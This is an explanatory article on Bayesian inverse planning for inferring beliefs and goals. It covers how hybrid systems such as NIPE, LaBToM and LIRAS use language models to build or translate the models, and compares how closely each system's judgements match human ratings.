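# Combining Bayesian inverse planning with large language models to infer mental states

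## How inverse planning infers mental states, and where hand-built models stop

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Bayesian inverse planning gives a computer part of that ability. It assumes that people act more or less sensibly given what they want and believe, and infers which wants and beliefs would have made their actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, set out an early version as an account of how people make sense of one another's behaviour. Later models of this kind closely matched human judgements, but only in small worlds that the researchers had fully described to the computer. Since 2023 several groups have used large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to supply parts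 of that description. A system that combines a language model with explicit Bayesian inverse planning is a hybrid.

Psychologists' standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief test. In the Sally-Anne version, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child must then say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the marble's actual location. The unexpected-contents version uses a misleading container, such as a crayon box with sweets in it, and the child must say what a newcomer will think is inside. Researchers disagree about when the ability appears. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) puts its development between the ages of four and six, while Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) write in *Understanding Social Reasoning in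 Language Models with Language Models* that infants arguably attribute mental states from 12 months.

Both versions of the test involve predicting what a person will think or do from what she has seen. In much everyday mind-reading, people instead work backwards from an action to the reason for it. For example, when somebody stops in the street, turns round and starts running, an onlooker must work out why from the movement alone.

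### From an action back to its causes

Inverse planning starts with a forward model, called the agent model, which is an assumed causal account of how observations, beliefs and goals produce actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) wrote this model as a Markov decision process, a formal description of the possible states of the world, the agent's available actions, and the effect of and penalty for each action. A planner, a program that works out which actions serve a given goal under given beliefs, then computes the expected value of each available action. In a maze where each step carries a penalty, the step with the highest expected value is the first one on the shortest route to the goal.

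Real people dither and take detours, so the model has to leave room for actions that are less than ideal. The usual device is the softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule:

P(action | goal, belief) = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the agent almost always picks the best one.

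Bayes' rule then reverses the direction. A hypothesis is one candidate mental state, such as "she wants the apple and thinks it is in the fridge". Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before the observer sees the action. The forward model supplies the action likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action if that hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the observer has taken the action into account:

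P(hypothesis | action) = P(action | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ sum of the same product over all hypotheses

Suppose a woman walks into a kitchen, passes an apple in plain view and goes to a closed cupboard. The observer considers three explanations.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Action likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the apple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| She wants biscuits and thinks they are in the cupboard | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
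| She wants biscuits and thinks they are in the fridge | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.275, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One short walk has changed the estimates of both her desire and her belief. The probability that she wants biscuits has gone from 0.5 to 0.82, and if she does want them, she is now eight times as likely to think they are in the cupboard as in the fridge.

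The likelihoods in the table come from the softmax rule. Suppose she has three options (take the apple, go to the cupboard, go to the fridge), and the best option under each hypothesis is worth one unit more than the other two. With β at about 2.08, she takes the best option with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The inference depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the same walk raises the probability of the cupboard hypothesis only to 0.48, because someone who acts that erratically might go to the cupboard for no reason. At β = 5, it reaches 0.98.

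Suppose she now opens the cupboard, finds no biscuits and goes on to the fridge. If a model held her belief fixed, it would give this move a likelihood of 0.1 under the hypothesis that she thought the biscuits were in the cupboard. The probability of that hypothesis would fall to 0.44, the same as that of the hypothesis that she had the fridge in mind all along. An ordinary observer would understand that she looked, learned something and changed her mind. To capture this, the model must represent what she can see and how seeing changes what she believes. The standard tool is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes an agent that acts on beliefs about a world it sees only in part. With this belief update, going to the fridge has a likelihood of 0.8 for anyone who wants biscuits, and the posterior probability that she first expected them in the cupboard rises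 to 0.86.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended inverse planning to beliefs and desires together. The fullest version came in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, where Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, split the likelihood of a single step into three factors:

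P(percept | situation) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(action | new belief, desire)

The percept term covers what is in the agent's line of sight. The belief term describes how the agent updates its own beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the action term is the planner with its softmax. Multiplying the three by the prior over old beliefs, desires and situations gives a score for every complete explanation of the step. For a longer sequence, the calculation is repeated for each action, and each new belief becomes the old belief of the next step.

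### How closely the models match people

In the first of their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, A, B or C. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 animations, the researchers varied the position of one goal, the dot's path and whether the wall in the middle of the grid had a gap in it. If a gap offers a short cut to B, a dot that goes around the wall is probably not heading for B, but the same path is not evidence against B if the wall is solid. The participants' ratings reflected this difference, as did the models'.

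Two further experiments used similar mazes. In one, 16 participants saw a dot's whole path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier moment. In the other, 23 participants watched an alien reach its goal from various starting points, then rated which of two routes it would take from a new one. The researchers compared three inverse planners, which differed in the kinds of goal they allowed, and a rule of thumb based only on the dot's latest move. The table gives each model's average cross-validated correlation with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

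| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best inverse planner in each experiment did very well, but the rule of thumb did nearly as well in two of the three, because most paths in a maze clearly lead to one goal, which any sensible method will identify. The evidence for inverse planning comes from the minority of paths where the latest move is ambiguous but the earlier ones are not, and from the prediction task, where the rule of thumb did much worse. No single model of goals did best in all three experiments, which matters a great deal for later work. People seemed to think in terms of changing goals in two experiments and intermediate stops in the third, and the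 researchers had to compare the models to find out which suited each task.

The dots in these mazes could see everything, so there was no need to infer what they believed. The 2017 study added beliefs. In one example, a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots, which might be filled by any two of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. A method that looks for goals only among the visible objects cannot reach this conclusion, because the Mexican truck is not in the scene.

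Baker and colleagues collected desire and belief ratings from 16 people on 78 scenarios of this sort, and analysed the 73 in which the student's behaviour made sense as rational action. When they averaged the scenarios within seven basic types, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. Across individual scenarios, the correlations were 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Nearly all of the scenario-level agreement on desires came from differences between the seven types. Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the small variations in people's desire ratings.

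The comparisons with simplified models are more informative, because they show that the parts of the full model depend on one another. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are could not predict people's belief ratings (a correlation of −0.02), and its correlation with their desire ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.91 for the full model. A version in which walking takes no effort reached only 0.10 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. A set of weights that tied the student's movements directly to the ratings matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires.

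In a second experiment, participants knew the agent's tastes and had to infer from its search where three food carts stood. The carts could occupy three places in any order, and each of two carts could be open or closed, which gives 24 possible worlds. Over 19 scenarios, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' inferences. The movement-based weights, which the researchers had to refit for this task, gave a correlation of 0.61.

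All these correlations measure agreement with human observers. The researchers scripted the paths, and neither the dots nor the student had real mental states to check the inferences against. The studies therefore show that inverse planning describes how people interpret behaviour in such scenes, but not whether those interpretations are correct.

### What the modeller had to supply

Both studies depended on a lot of preparation that the correlations do not reflect. Before any inference could begin, the researchers had to decide which mental variables to include and write down the possible states of the world, the hypotheses, a prior for each hypothesis, and a planner with its costs. This is manageable for a grid with three goals, but much harder for even a very plain story. For example, a model might have to infer what Tom wants and thinks when he gets home after midnight, sees a light under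 his flatmate's door, takes off his shoes and walks down the hall in his socks.

The state of a maze consists of the positions of the walls, the goals and the agent. In the food-truck task, Baker and colleagues could list every possible world, because a world was an assignment of trucks to parking spots. The facts that bear on Tom's behaviour, by contrast, include the hour, the light, the noise that shoes make on floorboards and perhaps a quarrel the week before. The story mentions some of these, and readers fill in the rest from general knowledge. Listing more facts would not solve the problem, because the number of possible worlds grows too quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible worlds, and Tom's belief would need a probability for each.

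Participants in the maze experiments knew that the dot was heading for A, B or C, but Tom's possible motives don't come as a fixed list. He may want to let his flatmate sleep, avoid a conversation or keep the hall clean, among other things. Builders of traditional models often have to define the hypothesis space by hand in advance, which Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) name as a main limit of these models in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. Leaving out a hypothesis can make the others look too probable, because Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed hypotheses, and the result doesn't show that one is missing. In the kitchen example, the woman might also want a glass from the cupboard. If this hypothesis has a prior of 0.2 and an action likelihood of 0.8, and the other priors are scaled down to make room, the probability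 that she wants biscuits and expects them in the cupboard drops from 0.73 to 0.42, level with the glass.

Even a complete list would need priors. The food-truck study used a roughly uniform prior over a grid of possible tastes and initial beliefs, which is reasonable when nothing is known about the student. In a story, a uniform prior is usually wrong. Most people who take off their shoes at midnight are trying to be quiet, for example, and readers already know this. The prior can change the answer a lot. If the woman in the kitchen nearly always wants fruit, with a prior of 0.9 for the apple and 0.05 for each biscuit hypothesis, then the apple is still the most probable after the same walk to the cupboard, at 0.67.

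The planner also needs a cost for each action. In a maze, this can be based on distance, and Baker and colleagues used 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. Nobody has a comparable scale for taking off one's shoes or saying "I'm fine" in a certain tone. Exact planning in a POMDP is also intractable in general, and even the food-truck grids required approximate methods. Modern solvers can handle millions of states, but someone still has to define the states and the rewards.

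The choice of variables is perhaps the hardest part to automate. The 2009 models left out belief, which was right for agents that could see everything. The 2017 model added belief but kept the student's desires fixed during an episode, which was right for a short walk to lunch. For Tom, it is unclear which variables to include. If he is avoiding his flatmate, the explanation may need his belief about whether she is awake and his belief about what she will conclude if she hears him creep past. A model without beliefs about other people's beliefs cannot express that explanation, but always including them adds vastly more hypotheses to score, most of them useless for most stories.

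Where the assumptions do hold, a hand-built inverse planner is hard to outperform. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who take nearly the shortest path to their destinations. They used an inverse planner with a Boltzmann likelihood as the approximate upper limit for every other method, because they had built the simulator and knew how its pedestrians chose their routes. They write that hand-specified dynamics and likelihood functions rarely hold outside controlled settings.

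### Why a language model alone did not seem enough

Language models have a broad if uneven knowledge of everyday things such as kitchens, flatmates and shoes, which hand-built planners lack. One could therefore drop the planner, give a language model the story and ask what Tom wants. This looked promising in early 2023. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had given classic false-belief tests to several language models and concluded that the best of them performed at about the level of a nine-year-old child.

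Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a detail or two in Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, then an advanced OpenAI model, correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In other versions, the probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a trusted friend had already told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark would think the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, though Mark had moved the cat himself.

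Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly and then fails on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply. His argument gives fair reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 had a general method for tracking beliefs, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. Gandhi and colleagues regard the transparent-container errors as mistakes about what a person can see, and report that adding a sentence saying that the person can see through the container reduces them in GPT-4, the next OpenAI model. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the stories one element at a time and reached the similar view that the models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. In the terms of the food-truck model,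 the fault would lie in the percept factor, and the belief and action factors might be sound. An explicit inverse planner keeps those factors separate, so a researcher can inspect and repair one of them, which is not possible with only a single answer from a language model.

Newer models do far better on the original tests, but those tests have been in print for so long that they were probably in the models' training data. Much of the later work therefore uses larger sets of new stories, four of which recur in the literature on hybrids. ToMi (Le and colleagues, 2019) consists of short computer-generated stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test, with questions that go as far as what one character thinks another thinks. BigToM (Gandhi and colleagues) has 5,000 items that GPT-4 helped to write from 200 causal templates. It asks for inferences both forwards, from what a character saw to a belief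 or action, and backwards, from an action to the belief behind it. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds deceptive claims between characters and asks five questions about each story, from where an object really is up to a fourth-order question about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the narrated story with a conversation whose participants have different information, and asks several types of question that all require the same underlying reasoning.

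Early results on these sets gave further reason to doubt prompting alone. On Hi-ToM, He and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 58.1% of the questions correctly when it only picked an option, and 59.9% when they asked it to explain its reasoning step by step. Explaining did not help on the stories with deception. A stricter score, which counts an answer only if the model also got all the easier questions about the same story right, fell from nearly perfect on the plain factual question to nearly zero on fourth-order questions.

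## Language models that write the model and leave the inference to a planner

The most cautious way to combine the two methods is to leave the inverse planner intact and use the language model only for work that researchers used to do by hand. The language model turns an English description into code that specifies the world, its rules and the agent's options. A conventional inverse planner then uses that code to infer what the agent wants and believes, and the language model takes no part in that inference.

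The three main systems of this kind write their code in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation in robotics and automated planning. A PDDL description names the types of object in the world, the predicates that can be true of them (such as a key being inside a box), and the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects. To unlock a door, for example, the player may have to stand beside it holding a key of the same colour, and the effect is that the door opens. A planner can use this description to search for the most efficient route to any goal, which gives the action values for the softmax rule.

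### NIPE: turning a described scene into code

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, tested the idea on an imaginary game show. Alice is on an obstacle course with a gold, a silver and a bronze trophy, some behind locked doors. A short text describes the course and what she has done so far, and the reader must judge which trophy she is trying to reach.

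GPT-3.5 translates the text one sentence at a time, guided by two or three examples of English paired with code. A sentence about the layout ("the bronze trophy is behind a red door") becomes a condition on the map, and a program that the researchers wrote draws a grid map that meets all the conditions. A sentence about the rules, such as which keys open which doors, becomes a PDDL action definition. NIPE treats a statement that Alice picked up two keys as a subgoal she has reached, and turns "three steps east" into a sequence of moves. The system discards any code that fails a set of validity checks and prompts GPT-3.5 again.

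The rest is ordinary inverse planning. The prior for each trophy is inversely proportional to the cost of the shortest plan for reaching it, so nearby trophies start out more probable. The standard search algorithm A* finds the cost of the best plan after each possible move, and the softmax rule converts these costs into action likelihoods. Because there are only three goals, the program can calculate the posterior exactly.

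One description shows why the planner matters. The gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. The priors are proportional to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, which makes bronze the least likely trophy before she moves. Her first three steps support silver and bronze equally and nearly rule out gold. The fourth takes her past the silver trophy. In a simple version with four directions of movement and β = 1, a player who wants the bronze takes that step with probability 0.71. A player who wants the silver would already be standing on it, so every direction is equally bad and the probability is 0.25. The posterior is 0.63 for bronze and 0.37 for silver. People and NIPE both strongly favoured bronze, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked directly, favoured silver.

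For the full experiment, Ying and colleagues wrote 18 descriptions and recruited 46 people. Each person rated the three trophies on a scale from 1 to 7 for seven of the descriptions. The researchers excluded six people who disagreed with the majority on most of the items. NIPE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with the average ratings, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did well when any key opened any door or when keys matched doors by colour. When the text stated the odd rule that a key opens only doors of a *different* colour, GPT-4's correlation with people fell to about zero and GPT-3.5's was negative. NIPE's correlation did not drop like this, even though its translator was GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 could write the rule down even though it could not reason with it, and the planner then applied the rule.

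This is good evidence for the division of labour, but the test conditions were very favourable to NIPE. Every description listed the possible trophies, and Alice could see the whole course, so NIPE never had to infer a belief. The researchers also wrote the map generator themselves. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat favours NIPE too, because NIPE's translator was given worked examples, while GPT-4 was given neither examples nor a prompt to reason step by step.

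### LaBToM: checking sentences about belief

People usually say that somebody thinks the key might be in the box, or is sure that it must be, rather than describing beliefs as probabilities. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a system called LaBToM to judge how well such sentences fit what a person does. Its inverse planner infers beliefs from behaviour, and its language model only translates the sentences.

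The experiment used a maze game in which a player wants one of four gems. Doors block the way to some gems, and the keys may be hidden in boxes that neither the player nor the observer can see into. Forty-two people watched animations of the game and wrote sentences about what the player believed. The researchers discarded unsuitable sentences and kept 469, of which 241 were about the player's beliefs when the animation stopped and 228 were about the player's beliefs at the start.

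LaBToM translates each sentence into a small formal language with its own terms for "believes", "knows", "might", "must" and similar words. Each term has a probability threshold. A player thinks something *might* be so if she gives it a probability of at least 0.20. The threshold is 0.30 for "may", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for plain "believes" and 0.95 for "must". The translator is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and a grammar blocks any output that could not become a well-formed formula. LaBToM searches the permitted outputs with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a small set of weighted hypotheses and reweights, drops and replaces them as evidence arrives. Here the hypotheses are ten partly written translations, and LaBToM uses the one with the highest weight at the end.

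Take the sentence "The player thinks there might be a key in box 3." Its translation is:

`believes(player, might(exists(key(K), inside(K, box3))))`

By the definition of "might", this means that the player assigns a probability of at least 0.20 to a key being in box 3. The observer does not know which belief the player holds, so LaBToM checks whether this condition is true for each of the inverse planner's candidate beliefs.

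Suppose there are three boxes, one key and only three candidate beliefs, all equally probable at first. The player walks to box 2, finds it empty and then walks to box 3. The likelihoods in this table are invented for illustration.

| Player's belief at the start | Thinks the key might be in box 3? | Likelihood of walking to box 2 | Likelihood of then walking to box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 2 (2/3) or box 1 (1/3) | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
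| Box 2 (2/3) or box 3 (1/3) | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Certainly box 3 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The walk to box 2 has an average likelihood of 0.45 if the sentence is true and 0.8 if it is false, so LaBToM's score for the sentence is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.8), or 0.36. After the walk to box 3, the score rises to 0.82. If the sentence used "must" instead of "might", only the third belief would make it true at first, and the score would be 0.11. Once box 2 turns out to be empty, a player with the second belief is also certain of box 3, so the "must" sentence reaches 0.82 as well.

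This score treats the sentence as equally likely to be true or false before any evidence. The ordinary posterior would have been 0.53 after the first walk, simply because two of the three beliefs on the list make the sentence true. The researchers found that starting from even odds matched people's judgments better. Raters seem to want positive evidence for a claim about belief, and to stay near the middle of the scale without it.

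To test the system, Ying and colleagues chose five sentences about current beliefs and five about initial beliefs for each of 20 animations. Two groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely the sentences were at several points in each animation. They also tested two simplified versions of LaBToM, and gave the same task to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept images as well as text. The table gives correlations with the human ratings, using the best prompt for each language model.

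| System | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, but the player heads straight for the gem without planning to fetch keys | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM, but the player always knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Like the food-truck study, the simplified versions show that a model needs a sound account of both planning and perception to recover beliefs from behaviour. GPT-4o achieved its result with a good deal of help, including a written narrative of the player's moves and other people's ratings of four sentences about the same animation. It still gave high ratings to many sentences that people thought very unlikely. A further test on all 469 sentences measured how often each model scored a sentence higher for the animation it described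 than for another animation in the same maze. LaBToM did so about 70% of the time, while GPT-4o did so for 59% of the sentences about current beliefs and 38% of those about initial beliefs.

The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same ratings that they used for the evaluation, which would normally raise a concern about overfitting. However, even the worst-fitting thresholds in the range they searched gave a correlation of 0.71. One reason may be that LaBToM, to keep the calculation manageable, considers only initial beliefs that divide probability into thirds. A probability of 2/3 is too low for "likely", "believes" or "must", and a probability of 1 is enough for all three, so these words apply to the same initial beliefs. The experiment therefore supports the distinction between "might" and "must" much better than the finer one between "likely" and "must".

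LaBToM also matches people poorly on sentences about what the player initially *knew*, where its correlation with their judgments was only 0.31 even with perfect translations. It defines knowledge as true belief, so when a player walks confidently towards the right box without having looked inside, it tends to infer that she knows what is there. People tend to say that she doesn't know yet. They seem to require that she has seen the contents or has some other good reason for her belief, and the formal language can't express that requirement.

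### LIRAS: building the world from text and pictures

For NIPE and LaBToM, researchers built much of the model of the game in advance. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) left more of that work to the language model. Their system, LIRAS, receives the instructions that human participants read and the frames of an animation, and builds a new model for each item. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, cheap Google model that can process images.

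Gemini first writes a PDDL description of the world from the instructions. It then fills in a settings file for the agent, which records whether the agent can see everything, what might be hidden and where, which goals are possible, and what each action might cost. Next, it records the contents of each frame, one grid square at a time, and LIRAS works out the agent's actions from the changes between frames. An inference engine then lists every combination of goals, rewards, costs and beliefs that the settings allow, and weights each by how well it explains the actions. When the agent can see everything, LIRAS leaves beliefs out of the model.

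The researchers took two of their tests from earlier psychology experiments. One was the set of 78 food-truck animations from 2017. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may pick up packages on the way. The observer infers how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package. The remaining tests used the game of doors, keys and gems. In the basic version, one key opens one door of the same colour. Three variants used the same pictures but described different rules in words, so that a door needed two keys, a key could be reused, or a key opened only doors of a different colour. In a fifth version, two players worked together. The table compares LIRAS with Gemini 2.0 Flash on its own and with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers). In the "no engine" column, Gemini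 wrote the same formal model but then had to answer the question itself. All figures are correlations with average human judgements.

| Test | LIRAS | LIRAS, no engine | Gemini alone | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
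| Keys: basic rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Keys: two per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Keys: reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Keys: different colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Keys: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The most informative results are in the "no engine" column, where Gemini was given the complete formal model but could not draw the inferences that the engine drew from it. In the food-truck task, its answers were almost unrelated to people's. Much of LIRAS's success must therefore come from the explicit inference, at least with a language model as weak as this one.

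Ying and colleagues write in their abstract that LIRAS outperforms state-of-the-art models "across all domains", but o3 had the higher correlation on three of the nine measures, and the two were nearly level on a fourth. LIRAS was clearly ahead on food trucks, on the astronaut's rewards and on reusable keys. In one maze, the player walks past two nearby blue keys towards the right-hand side. Under the basic rules, people and LIRAS rate gem B, which needs no key, as the player's probable goal. If keys are reusable, one blue key on the right would open both doors protecting gem A, and people and LIRAS then rate A and B about equally. The other models still rated B higher. LIRAS's advantage over o3 is partly its consistency. Its correlations all lie between 0.74 and 0.87, while o3's range from 0.33 to 0.81.

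In a rough comparison on the food-truck task, LIRAS matched the original hand-built model on beliefs but fell well short on desires. The hand-built model's correlations across individual scenarios were 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires. This is impressive for a model that no human had written for the task, though LIRAS had more help than the phrase "on the fly" in the paper's full title implies. The researchers added the permitted actions and the grid size to the instructions, and the prompt contained a worked example in which balls are hidden in boxes, one kind of terrain blocks the view and different terrains have different costs. Those are the main features of the food-truck and astronaut tasks. Gemini had to recognise which of them applied and fill in the details, but the researchers had already decided what kinds of detail there could be. AutoToM, another hybrid from 2025, tries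 to choose the mental variables automatically.

### Models made to order outside the maze

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to situations that don't fit on a grid. Participants read about tug-of-war matches, canoe races and biathlons, then judged how strong each athlete was, how much effort the athlete had made in a given match, and who would win the next one. The paper's system used Llama 3.1 70B to translate the results into code, write out relevant background knowledge in English (for instance, that stronger athletes tend to row faster), and turn it all into a probabilistic program that can generate random tournaments. The system ran this program many times and kept only the runs that reproduced the reported results. The strength and effort values in those runs formed the posterior.

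The program's judgements were generally closer to people's than those of the same language model answering directly or step by step, although they were roughly tied on the biathlon. The gap was widest in the third experiment, where other participants had added details such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle. A hand-built model would have had no variable for these. The language models on their own often gave too much weight to a single surprising result, whereas the program weighed it against the athlete's record. Effort is at least close to a mental state, but the program treats it as a quantity that varies at random from match to match. The program has no planner and does not model why an athlete would choose to try harder, so it is related to inverse planning but is not an example of it.

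*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, by Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), extended inverse planning proper to everyday stories. Their model explains what two people do together by how much they want something, how much effort each option takes, and how uncomfortable it would be given their relationship. Discomfort is the riskiness of the action multiplied by (1 − intimacy)^γ, where intimacy runs from 0 to 1 and γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. If two people share a burrito by taking bites from it, that suggests they are close. The evidence is weaker if the nearest knife is at another food truck, because they may just be avoiding the effort of getting it.

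Chen and colleagues wrote these equations by hand and left them fixed. The language model read each story, proposed other things the pair could have done, and scored every option for how well it met the goal, how much effort it took and how risky it was. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the combined model's predictions correlated with people's changes of opinion at about 0.99. This figure is not comparable with the LIRAS figures because it uses averages over many stories in each condition, which smooth away differences between stories. Comparing versions of the model is more informative. Without the discomfort term, the model could not explain why people drew different conclusions about friends and colleagues. Weights fitted to stories about food predicted judgements about sharing a bed, lending a phone or confiding a secret almost as well as weights fitted to stories about those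 situations.

### Exact inference from an inexact translation

Once a translation exists, a system like NIPE computes exactly what follows from it. Anyone can read the rules, goals and probabilities, change one of them and rerun the inference, which makes it possible to trace a mistake to its source. In the LaBToM study, replacing the automatic translations with correct ones written by hand raised the overall correlation with people's judgments from 0.76 to 0.81. The remaining disagreement must come from something else, such as the definition of knowledge or the assumptions about planning. When a language model simply gives an answer, there is no way to separate its errors by source.

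Exact inference from a wrong description gives a wrong answer with full confidence. In one NIPE story, the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door and the bronze is behind a red one. A key opens only doors of a different colour, and Alice picks up a red key, so she must want gold or silver. If the translator dropped the "not" from the colour rule, the code would still run, but the planner would infer that she wanted bronze. The posterior would not reveal the error, though a person who read the rule in the code would spot it quickly.

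One version of LaBToM had to translate sentences straight into comparisons of probabilities, without the intermediate terms for "believes" and "might". For "The player believes that box 3 is empty", its formula required both that the player believe this and that the box be empty. The formula was grammatical, but it could never be true of a false belief, which is what theory-of-mind tests check for. Only 42% of this version's translations were equivalent to the correct ones, compared with 91% when the formal language had words that resembled the English ones. The grammar also helped, since the same language model was only 69% accurate without it. Keeping the formal language close to ordinary speech seems to matter at least as much as the choice of language model.

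Newer language models translate better. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video-game testers had written in informal English. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. But a story requires many correct translations. If each sentence has a 96% chance of being translated correctly and the errors are independent, a ten-sentence story has only a 66% chance of being translated without error.

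Automatic checks catch some of these errors, mainly those that stop the code from running. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, found that generated PDDL often let a planner run successfully even though it did not match the reference description of the problem. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives examples of subtler faults, such as separate predicates for a tile being "clear" and being "free". If one action makes a tile free and the next requires it to be clear, the planner will treat the tile as blocked. In ordinary planning, a mistake like this may show up when no plan can be found, but in inverse planning it may only make some actions look less sensible than they were, which the system will then attribute to the agent's goals or beliefs.

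Keeping several translations would be a partial remedy. For "The player initially expected to find a key in box 3", LaBToM's sampler gave 67% of the weight to a formula with "likely" and 32% to one with plain "believes", which the researchers considered correct. LaBToM used only the "likely" formula. Averaging over both would have made the final score reflect the uncertainty about how to translate the sentence. NIPE and LIRAS also used a single valid translation for each item, because the researchers saw little variation between samples. Such consistency is only limited evidence that a translation is correct, since a language model can make the same mistake every time.

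Even when the translation is perfect, the formal language must be able to describe the world. LIRAS cannot handle continuous spaces or agents who compete with one another, and it needs explicit statements of facts that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. The computation needed for exact inference also grows quickly. In LaBToM's largest puzzles, the keys could be arranged in nine ways, which gives 165 possible initial beliefs. Combining these with the nine arrangements and four gems makes 5,940 hypotheses, and the program took up to 20 seconds to process each action. With 100 arrangements there would be nearly 69 million hypotheses. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) avoids this kind of enumeration by describing an agent's behaviour directly as a program, without listing every goal the agent might have.

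In a story like Tom's, the planner needs a cost for each of his options before the enumeration can begin, and neither PDDL nor a search algorithm can supply one. Chen and colleagues obtained such costs by asking a language model to score each option, so its judgement affects the inference as well as the description of the scene. BIP-ALM and LIMP go further and replace the planner with a language model that judges how likely each action is.

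## Language models that judge how likely an action is: BIP-ALM and LIMP

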